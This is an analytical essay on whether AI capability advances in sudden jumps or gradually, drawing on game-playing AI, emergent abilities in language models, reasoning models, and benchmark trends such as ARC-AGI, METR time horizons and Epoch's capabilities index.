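Chess is a good test of this because programmers had worked on it intensively for decades. AlphaZero's score against Stockfish implies a lead of about 52 rating points. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported an earlier 100-game match that implied a lead of about 100. The best chess programs gained about 47 points a year between 2006 and 2020, so AlphaZero was one or two years of progress ahead of a version of Stockfish that was already about a year old. These figures probably understate the difference, because frequent draws compress chess ratings at the top, and AlphaZero also beat a newer Stockfish comfortably. Still, nearly the same algorithm that finished a decade or so ahead of trend in Go finished only slightly ahead in chess, even though it learned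 chess extraordinarily quickly.

Yudkowsky answered that DeepMind was after generality, since chess programs were already so strong that making them stronger was uninteresting. On this view, the jump was in the ability to master several games with one algorithm. AI Impacts questioned whether anyone had put much effort into that before, but said it had not investigated. The 2018 paper mentions existing general game-playing systems and calls them comparatively weak, so there had been some effort. These systems probably received far less attention than chess programs, so this may be another neglected field. AI Impacts added that one jump among many recent advances in AI would not make jumps elsewhere much more likely.

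### How long AI takes to cross the human range

Yudkowsky has argued that the range of human intelligence is narrow. *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* illustrates this with an AI that reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030. It might then match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day, because people's brains differ much less from each other than from those of other animals.

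Data on particular tasks point the other way. AI Impacts (2020) measured how long AI took to get from weak to excellent human performance:

| Task | Range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any person | About 49 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to better than any person | Over 30 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any person | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
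| ImageNet, classifying photographs | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

Some of the starting dates are rough. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) relies on an unsourced diagram that puts a program at beginner level in 1957. The end of the chess range is firmer, since the program Rybka had a rating of 2,902 in 2006, higher than any person has ever had. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) establishes only that programs were better than beginners by 1987.

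These programs kept improving after they passed the best human players. The top chess rating rose by about another 650 points by 2020. The record supports Bensinger's claim that AI would not settle at human level. It does not support the idea that AI must move quickly through the human range, because in most of these games AI needed decades of ordinary progress to get from the bottom of that range to the top.

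How quickly AI crosses the human range depends largely on where that range begins. Go programs took nearly 30 years to get from beginner to strong amateur, then less than two to beat the best professionals. A beginner at physics contributes nothing to research, so the more relevant range for scientific AI may run from a competent graduate to a leading scientist. The figures for Go suggest that a new design could cross that range quickly. At the older rate of progress, the 1,800 or so points between Crazy Stone and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol would still have taken only nine years.

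*Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* offers three possible reasons why the range of human ability looks so wide. People may play chess badly because their brains evolved for other things, just as a child whose powerful computer ran only Minecraft would have to build a slow calculator out of blocks. Programs may also be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that their average stays within the human range for years. Or people may really vary enormously in ability. AI would then have a wide range to cross, but evolution would have crossed a great distance quickly, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. A commenter on the essay who plays both chess and Go well thought that computing power had limited chess programs, while a lack of good algorithms had limited Go programs. If so, progress towards AGI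 will be sudden or gradual depending on whether computing power or algorithms are holding it back.

A related argument is that competition with people creates a threshold, because an AI slightly worse than a worker is not worth hiring and one slightly better is. A small gain in ability could therefore produce a large gain in value. Games exaggerate this effect because one side has to lose. A Go program's chance of winning rises from 9% to 91% as it goes from 400 Elo points below its opponent to 400 above, which can make four years of steady progress look like a sudden jump. AI Impacts replies that workers differ in skill, so there is no single level to beat, and that an AI will overtake even one particular worker on different tasks at different times. The threshold would matter most where an employer has to choose either an AI or a person for the whole job.

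### What was special about Go

Go is a single narrow task, and AlphaZero's generality was limited because DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. Bensinger himself points out that AlphaGo could reason only about board positions, and that reasoning about the physical world raises different kinds of problems.

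These programs also had a perfect simulator. AlphaGo Zero was programmed with the rules of Go, so it could work out the result of any move without error and play 29 million games against itself in 40 days, with a definite winner each time. Chemists have to test their ideas with experiments, which take time and often give unclear results. According to AI Impacts, DeepMind's 2020 program MuZero matched the earlier programs' results without being given the rules, but it still learned from enormous numbers of quick games with definite winners. A research AI could learn this way more easily in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, than in biology.

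Even within Go, the programs had weaknesses. AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn early. In 2022, researchers used machine learning to find odd strategies that let people beat the best Go programs. A rating summarises results against the opponents a program has played, so a program can be rated thousands of points above every person and still lose to someone who knows its weaknesses.

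## Language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4

DeepMind had to train a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. A single training run gives a large language model some ability to translate, write code, answer medical questions and do arithmetic. No earlier kind of AI had gained so many abilities at once, so if generality causes sudden jumps in capability, language models are a good place to look for one.

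### Predicting the next word

A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Training compares these probabilities with the word that actually followed, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that word slightly more probable. The model's average error over $N$ words, called its loss, is

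$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came $i$th. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39. At one half, the loss would be 0.69.

A language model can learn arithmetic and law without being deliberately taught either. Its training text contains sums and court judgments, and a model that can follow them predicts their next words better. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, therefore calls language an "AGI-complete" task in an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, meaning that a system that masters language also gains a much wider range of abilities.

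Loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, parameters and text. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws, and a simple one has the form

$$L(C) = a\,C^{-b},$$

where $C$ is the computing power used in training and $a$ and $b$ are constants. If $b$ is 0.05, ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by about 11%, and ten million times as much lowers it by about 55%. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, note that such curves have held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Few trends in technology are so regular. But people use language models to get things done, and a steady fall in loss doesn't guarantee a steady rise in what a model can do.

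OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and could attempt many tasks without specific training for them, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes. It could write poetry and a few coherent paragraphs, but longer passages often turned into gibberish, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025).

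GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It popularized few-shot learning, in which a user writes a few worked examples into the prompt, such as three film reviews marked "good" or "bad", then an unmarked fourth. The model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. Before this, developers usually had to retrain a model for each new task. Wei and colleagues point out that other researchers had tried the same set-up before GPT-3, so few-shot learning worked poorly at first and became useful as models grew.

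OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Bubeck and colleagues showed that it could solve unfamiliar problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, and called this "sparks" of AGI.

### Abilities that appear at a certain size

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples from published tests of models by OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and others. Typically, scores are no better than chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply. The table shows some of the points at which they found this, ordered by the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

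| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers, with the working written out | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Solving mathematical word problems step by step | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1 × 10²³ |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Answering trick questions truthfully | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
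| Understanding a word's meaning in context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

GPT-3 scored no better than chance on the test in the last row, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the design might be at fault, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored well above chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and far more computing power. Experts had taken a missing ability as a sign of a flaw in the design, when more computing power was enough to produce it. People who think today's models lack an essential ingredient could be making the same mistake, though one example is not enough to show that they are.

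These results compare models by size, not release date. OpenAI published several sizes of GPT-3 together, so a step between two of them on a chart doesn't show a change over time. Such a step becomes a jump over time only if one generation of models falls below the threshold and the next exceeds it, as happened with three-digit addition between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Pocket calculators had been adding three-digit numbers for decades, so even that was a jump only among language models.

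The thresholds are also far apart. The last ability in the table took about 28,000 times as much computing power as the first. If abilities appear one at a time over such a wide range, a model's overall capability grows fairly steadily even though each ability arrives suddenly. Overall capability would jump only if many abilities shared a threshold, or if one ability made most of the others possible.

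The exam in 57 subjects, from history to law, comes closest to showing a shared threshold across fields. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues found this striking because it might mean that broad knowledge requires a certain scale. But the exam's format may explain the result instead. Every subject used multiple-choice questions, and a model that cannot match an answer to its letter will score at chance however much it knows.

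The model size at which an ability appears can also change when methods improve. Wei and colleagues reported that training models to follow written instructions hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon trained much smaller models of a different design to follow instructions.

### Sudden scores from steady skill

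In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many emergent abilities come from the way researchers score the tests. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig explain the argument with arithmetic on five-digit numbers. If a model gets credit only when the whole answer is right, small models score zero and larger ones suddenly score well. If the test includes shorter sums and gives credit for each correct digit, the score rises gradually with model size.

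Suppose a model has the same chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right. If that chance is 50%, it gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 80% this rises to 33%, and at 95% to 77%. A researcher who looked only at complete answers would see almost no success and then a sudden jump, even though the model's accuracy on each digit had improved steadily.

Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves. They re-examined six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores had not improved. But they thought strict marking was at best part of the explanation, because emergent abilities also appear on multiple-choice tests, where no answer is partly correct.

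Multiple-choice tests can also hide progress. A model gets a question right only if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. With four options, the probability it gives the correct one could rise from 5% to 24% without changing its score. Across thousands of unrelated questions, the total score should still rise gradually, because the model would start getting different questions right at different sizes. A sharp rise on such a test therefore suggests that many of the questions depend on one skill.

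Long tasks exaggerate steady improvement much more than five-digit sums do. Suppose a task has 50 steps, every step has to be right, and errors are independent:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all 50 right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 95% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 61% | 0.5 |

If the error rate per step starts at 10% and halves every year, the success rate in successive years is 0.5%, 8%, 28%, 53% and 73%. A straight line through the first two values gives 15% for the third year, so the actual 28% is nearly two years ahead of that trend. The error rate stays exactly on trend throughout, so anyone who measures single steps can predict the change, as with Shulman's long chains of reasoning.

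The sudden success is still real for someone who needs the whole task done. A company that wants to delegate a 50-step job without supervising it has no use for a system that succeeds once in 200 attempts, but might well use one that succeeds more than half the time. Better scoring would have helped the company foresee this change, but the change would have been just as large.

How suddenly a model becomes more useful in practice depends on how easily its errors can be caught and corrected. If a person checks each step, a better model needs fewer corrections, falling from five per job to one every two jobs, and its usefulness grows gradually. If only the final result is easy to check, the user can run the model repeatedly, and a model that succeeds 8% of the time will need about 13 attempts on average. Usefulness rises most abruptly where mistakes are hard to notice or impossible to undo,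 as in some scientific experiments but not most programming.

### Whether some abilities really do appear abruptly

More recent work suggests that scoring only partly explains sudden jumps in ability. Training starts from random parameters, so two models with the same design and data can end up with different abilities. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that on some tasks the results split into two groups, with some runs succeeding and others failing. Larger models are more likely to succeed. The split remained under continuous measures of loss, so strict scoring had not created it.

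Suppose the share of successful training runs rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% over five sizes of model. The average over many runs rises steadily, but a developer who trains only one model at each size could see three failures followed by two successes, and might conclude that the ability appears at the fourth size. Another developer could first see it at the second size. The largest models are too expensive to train dozens of times, so which generation first has a given ability could depend on luck.

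*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause inside the models. It examines Pythia, a family of small language models saved at many points in training, using ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, the model reads a list of numbers, then the beginning of the same list again, and must give the next number. The probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten runs succeeded at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

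The leap came when the model learned which earlier parts of the text to use. Language models contain many attention heads, components that determine which earlier words the model draws on as it predicts the next one. For the list task, some heads had to learn to attend to the previous number and others to the matching place in the first list. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the version just after the leap into the version just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier version already had nearly everything else the task required.

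Baherwani and colleagues then built an artificial task that shows the all-or-nothing pattern more clearly. The model is given 16 random ones and zeros and has to produce 16 more, each of which depends on whether three particular inputs contain an odd number of ones. A model that has found two of the three inputs still does no better than chance, because the third can always reverse the answer. Training therefore alternated between long periods without progress and sharp improvements, as the model learned one output after another. When they nudged the model towards the right inputs, it learned smoothly and almost immediately.

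This is some evidence for the jump view. Christiano expects a slightly worse version of anything valuable to be nearly as valuable, but here two thirds of a solution inside a language model is worth nothing, like a bomb with too little uranium. However, the abilities are tiny, and GPT-3 had over 400 times as many parameters as the largest of these models. The leaps also happened during training. By the end, every model above a modest size could do the list task, so a buyer comparing finished models would not have noticed the leaps.

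Overall loss falls smoothly despite such leaps, probably because it averages over a huge number of small skills that models learn at different times. A jump to AGI through this mechanism would require a single pattern that matters to much of cognition and that models learn only once they are very large. These experiments found nothing like that, though experiments on small models can't rule it out.

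### Whether AGI has already appeared

In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that models such as ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude were already the first examples of AGI. Earlier AI did only what its engineers had trained it to do, while these models could work on almost any topic, in dozens of languages and in some cases with images and sound. A user could give them a new task just by describing it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged that the models invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but could run programs of any kind.

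They see "a meaningful discontinuity between narrow and general intelligence", yet they also cite Schaeffer and his colleagues to argue that general intelligence is continuous. The two claims are compatible if generality is a new way of working that can begin at a low level of capability. In his interview with Musser, Agüera y Arcas treated generality and level of capability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. If he is right, the first general systems did start a new curve, as the jump view predicts, but at a low level.

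Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks reached a similar conclusion about newer models in a 2026 commentary in *Nature*. They argue that we credit other people with general intelligence because of how they talk and solve problems, and should judge machines by the same evidence. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, they divide this evidence into three levels. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, and the second is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal in an academic olympiad and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. They think current models meet both. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they do not require because hardly any person achieves it.

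In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that a big enough look-up table could produce any set of typed answers without being intelligent, so behaviour alone cannot show that a system is intelligent. Another philosopher, Daniel Story, noticed that the commentary first defines general intelligence by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, and later calls it biased to require a body, though some of those tasks involve movement. Maudlin's objection matters less to whether there would be a jump than to whether the system would be intelligent, because a look-up table that could do every scientist's job would transform the world just as suddenly as a real mind.

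Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, replied in *Nature* with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. A longer version of the reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that AGI originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar situations. High test scores are poor evidence of this, since developers can train models on the tests or on very similar material. The longer version adds that models depend on people to set tasks and correct errors, and cites an economist who expects AI to raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

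Some of their evidence is already dated. They dismissed AI's mathematical results as fast recombination of known techniques, sometimes applied to obscure problems. OpenAI has since disclosed its proposed solution to the well-known Navier–Stokes problem. AGI Society also lists a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. Their complaint about flexibility has held up better. Ben Goertzel, an early advocate of AGI research, told Musser that Astra is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

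François Chollet, who created the ARC series of tests, proposed a practical criterion for AGI, which Marcus quotes with approval in *AGI versus “broad, shallow intelligence”*. AGI will have arrived when it is no longer easy to find problems that ordinary people can solve without training and AI cannot. By this criterion, its arrival would probably be gradual, because such problems would become harder and harder to find and nobody could identify the day when finding them stopped being easy.

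People who follow AI closely disagree by about a decade over when the first AGI arrives. Agüera y Arcas thinks it came with the first large language models. Brockman thinks it may have come with Astra (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*), though OpenAI does not officially call Astra AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029 (24matins, 2026, *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028*).

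If AGI existed by 2023, it arrived without a decisive jump. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig named models from four companies, so no single developer was far ahead of everyone else, and each model had recognisable predecessors. If a system had left all earlier AI far behind, experts probably would not have argued for years about whether AGI had appeared. This is evidence against the "brain in a box" picture for anyone who accepts Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition of AGI.

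Proponents of the jump view do not accept this claim. Bensinger chose his threshold of STEM-level AGI so that GPT-4 would fall below it, and on that definition the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 does not test the jump view. It does show that a machine can acquire many kinds of cognition together, from one simple training goal, while each model remains fairly close to the last. That makes a jump caused by breadth itself less likely, but it is little evidence against a jump caused by an ability that language models still lack.

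### How AI companies revised their views

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* stated, "We used to view the development of AGI as a discontinuous moment", when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. The company now saw the first AGI as one in a series of increasingly useful systems. It attributed its initial refusal to release GPT-2 in full to the old view, in which developers had to treat weak systems with great caution as practice for the decisive one. In the new view, developers learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one. The only evidence the statement gives for the change of view is that models have become steadily more useful over the years.

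The change was also less recent than it sounds, because OpenAI had already described the first AGI as a point on a continuum in a 2023 post. OpenAI also warned there that an AGI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, so it was rejecting a jump without ruling out a fast takeoff.

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release of GPT-2 and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He wrote on X that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each stage, as the company now recommends. He said none of that caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. If he is right, the caution is not evidence that people at OpenAI expected a sudden jump, and the lack of harm from GPT-2 does not count against that view.

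Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that learning from each release works best when releases are frequent and the changes small. He was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one another. Brockman, for example, called Astra a "generational leap", and OpenAI delayed its release for extra safety tests after finding that Astra might be the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability.

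*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, by a researcher at MIRI, objects to OpenAI's use of the word "continuous". It points out that forecasters usually use the word for progress that stays on its past trend. But OpenAI also expected AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and thought the resulting world would probably differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s. The response calls this a reasonable prediction, but one that depends on new processes, such as AI improving itself, and not on existing trends. The researcher suspects that OpenAI was using "continuous" to mean slow and manageable, which hardly fits such a forecast.

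OpenAI's forecast is consistent if it concerns the size of the gap between one system and the next, because many small steps can come in rapid succession. That possibility is a greater problem for the conclusion about safety, because learning from each system takes time. If the steps come weeks apart, developers may have little more opportunity to learn than they would after a jump.

In its safety plan of April 2025, Google DeepMind assumed "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability will not leap while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still become very fast under this assumption if AI starts to supply much of the research effort.

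## Reasoning models and agents, 2024 to 2026

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by training bigger ones on more text. In September of that year, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers were already tracking language models on several measures, so they can check how far the new method raised AI performance above its earlier trend.

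### How the new models work

A reasoning model starts as an ordinary language model. Developers then give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums with known results or programs that have to pass a set of tests. The model attempts each problem many times and writes out its working each time. Training makes the working that led to right answers more probable and the working that led to wrong answers less so. In one common version, the size of the adjustment for attempt $i$ depends on

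$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar{r}$ is the average over all attempts at the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success counts 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 fail, every attempt counts zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore works best on problems that the model can already solve occasionally, which is a reason to expect it to extend a model's abilities outwards from what it can do now.

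This is reinforcement learning, which AlphaGo Zero also used to learn from wins and losses. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction.

An agent is a model that software runs in a loop, sometimes for hours. The model writes a command, perhaps to search the web or run a program. The software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next command. Reasoning models made much better agents than earlier models, partly because they were better at detecting their own mistakes, and a long task gives an agent many chances to make them.

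### ARC-AGI

Chollet designed the first ARC test, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to measure how well a system adapts to tasks it has never seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy, but language models could hardly do it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

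In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. The GPT models had gained five points in four years. At that rate, they would have needed more than 50 more years to reach even the lower of o3's scores.

That figure depends on leaving out other kinds of program. Simple programs that tried rules by brute force had scored up to 50% years earlier, and by the time of the o3 test, cheap entries to an open competition could together score 81% on a similar set of hidden puzzles. These programs could do nothing else, so o3 was still a big advance for general-purpose models. But o1 had already scored much higher than GPT-4o, so even among those models the advance took at least two steps.

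The o3 preview was also expensive. It cost about $26 a puzzle at the lower setting and $4,560 at the higher one, while a person would do a puzzle for about $5. Like the first nuclear bombs, it was a jump in performance but not in performance per dollar. OpenAI had trained it on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize did not know how much that had helped. OpenAI released a different version of o3 to the public four months later.

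Chollet guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning for one that solved the puzzle, somewhat as AlphaZero searches through moves. Like Ruthenis, he thought that ordinary language models could only apply procedures they had already stored, and that no amount of extra computing power would have given GPT-4 these scores. If so, no one could have predicted o3 by extending the trend of 2019 to 2023. The jump view makes the same claim about trends among systems that lack an essential ingredient. But Chollet did not think that adding the ingredient had produced AGI, because o3 still failed some very easy puzzles.

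ARC Prize then made the tests harder. Early results suggested that o3 would score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format. ARC Prize's *Results* gives GPT-5.6 a score of 92.5% in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games without instructions, followed in spring 2026. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every one of its environments. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers the two earliest scores in this table:

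| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's set-up | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

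The scores before September appear to come from the standard set-up, so Astra's comparable score is 62.7%. Between GPT-5.5 and Opus 5, the record rose by about 30 points in three months. At that rate it would have reached about 43% by Astra's release, so Astra was about two months ahead of trend. By the same calculation, Opus 5 was seven months ahead of its own trend, but that trend covered only eleven weeks.

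According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored at least 96.7% in OpenAI's set-up at every level of reasoning effort, while its scores in the standard set-up ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. ARC Prize called Astra a noticeable step-function change. Six weeks later, a Google model scored 97%.

Tests like these tend to make progress look abrupt, because ARC Prize builds each one from tasks that people find easy and current models fail. Scores therefore start near zero and can only rise. Once a model has inferred how a game works, it also usually plays about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even after it could win. This pattern is closer to a sudden jump than a gradual improvement, but it applies to one game at a time.

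### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI can do on its own, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve of roughly this form:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ controls how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when $t = h$, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The horizon describes a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and the model usually finishes several times faster.

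The first five estimates below are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last is from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
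| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The longest horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. Measured only from 2023 it doubled every 131 days, and from 2024 every 89 days. Since horizons grow by doubling, the size of a jump is

$$d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{h_{\text{new}}}{h_{\text{old}}}\right) - \text{time since the old record},$$

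where $d$ is the doubling time. Suppose $d$ is four months and a new model has four times the previous best horizon. Four times is two doublings, so the model makes eight months of progress at once. If the old record is two months old, two of those months were due anyway and the jump is six months.

AI Impacts' threshold of ten years of progress for a large jump is almost meaningless in a field moving this fast. Ten years is 30 doublings, which would take a five-hour horizon to about 600,000 years. Even a one-year jump would multiply the horizon by eight.

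Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5 and had about 2.25 times its horizon. With a doubling time of 131 days, that is a jump of about 80 days ahead of the trend. The confidence interval runs from no jump to one of about 13 months.

The estimates have become less useful since then. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, was already at that limit. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used the model's results on other tests to guess that its horizon was around 40 hours. He guessed about six hours at 80% reliability, which would be six months of progress in two months, or a four-month jump.

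The trend itself has several problems. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it thought would take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means the steep rise from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o in 2024 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 probably overstates how much the models improved.

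*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This matters less for measuring jumps than for measuring individual horizons, because an error that shifts every model's horizon by the same factor leaves the ratio between two models unchanged.

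*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes progress as somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jumps, in the period when developers first greatly scaled up reinforcement learning. An eight-hour time horizon by August 2025 had seemed possible, but GPT-5 reached less than half of that.

One result from 2026 does look like a large jump. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well Astra does when it has to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers had used models up to April 2026 to forecast a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra, released that September, probably reached 15 to 40 minutes. A horizon of 30 minutes would be three or four years ahead of the forecast, and even 8 minutes, the bottom of the wider range, would be more than a year ahead. The estimate is rough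 because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, and other models released that summer may account for part of the gap. The measure also excludes written reasoning, which lets models do far more.

### Epoch's index

The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score among models without reasoning rose by 6 points a year. After the first reasoning models appeared, the best score among all models rose by 14 points a year.

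o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, when the old trend predicted about 131.4. That is a jump of some ten months, or anywhere from three to thirteen months given the uncertainty in its score. But the rate of 6 points a year includes some models that came out after o1-mini. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record had risen by only about 3 points a year, and on that basis the jump was nearly two years.

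No later record on the index was nearly as large a jump. Between o1 in December 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, twelve models set new records, and none was more than about two months ahead of the new, steeper trend. The arrival of reasoning models brought a moderate jump followed by fast, regular progress, which looks much like Soares's picture of a new kind of system starting on a steeper curve.

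AI progress may have sped up again in 2026. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Anthropic used its own version of Epoch's capabilities index to compare the rate of progress before and after several earlier models. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, progress up to Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.28 times as fast after the earlier model as before it, depending on which model was chosen.

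Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any such scale can show whether a step is big or small. Each degree on a thermometer marks the same change in temperature, but nobody knows whether a rise from 130 to 136 on a capability index is the same amount of improvement as a rise from 150 to 156. Converting points into years doesn't fully solve the problem, because the conversion assumes a straight trend line, and stretching part of the scale would bend that line.

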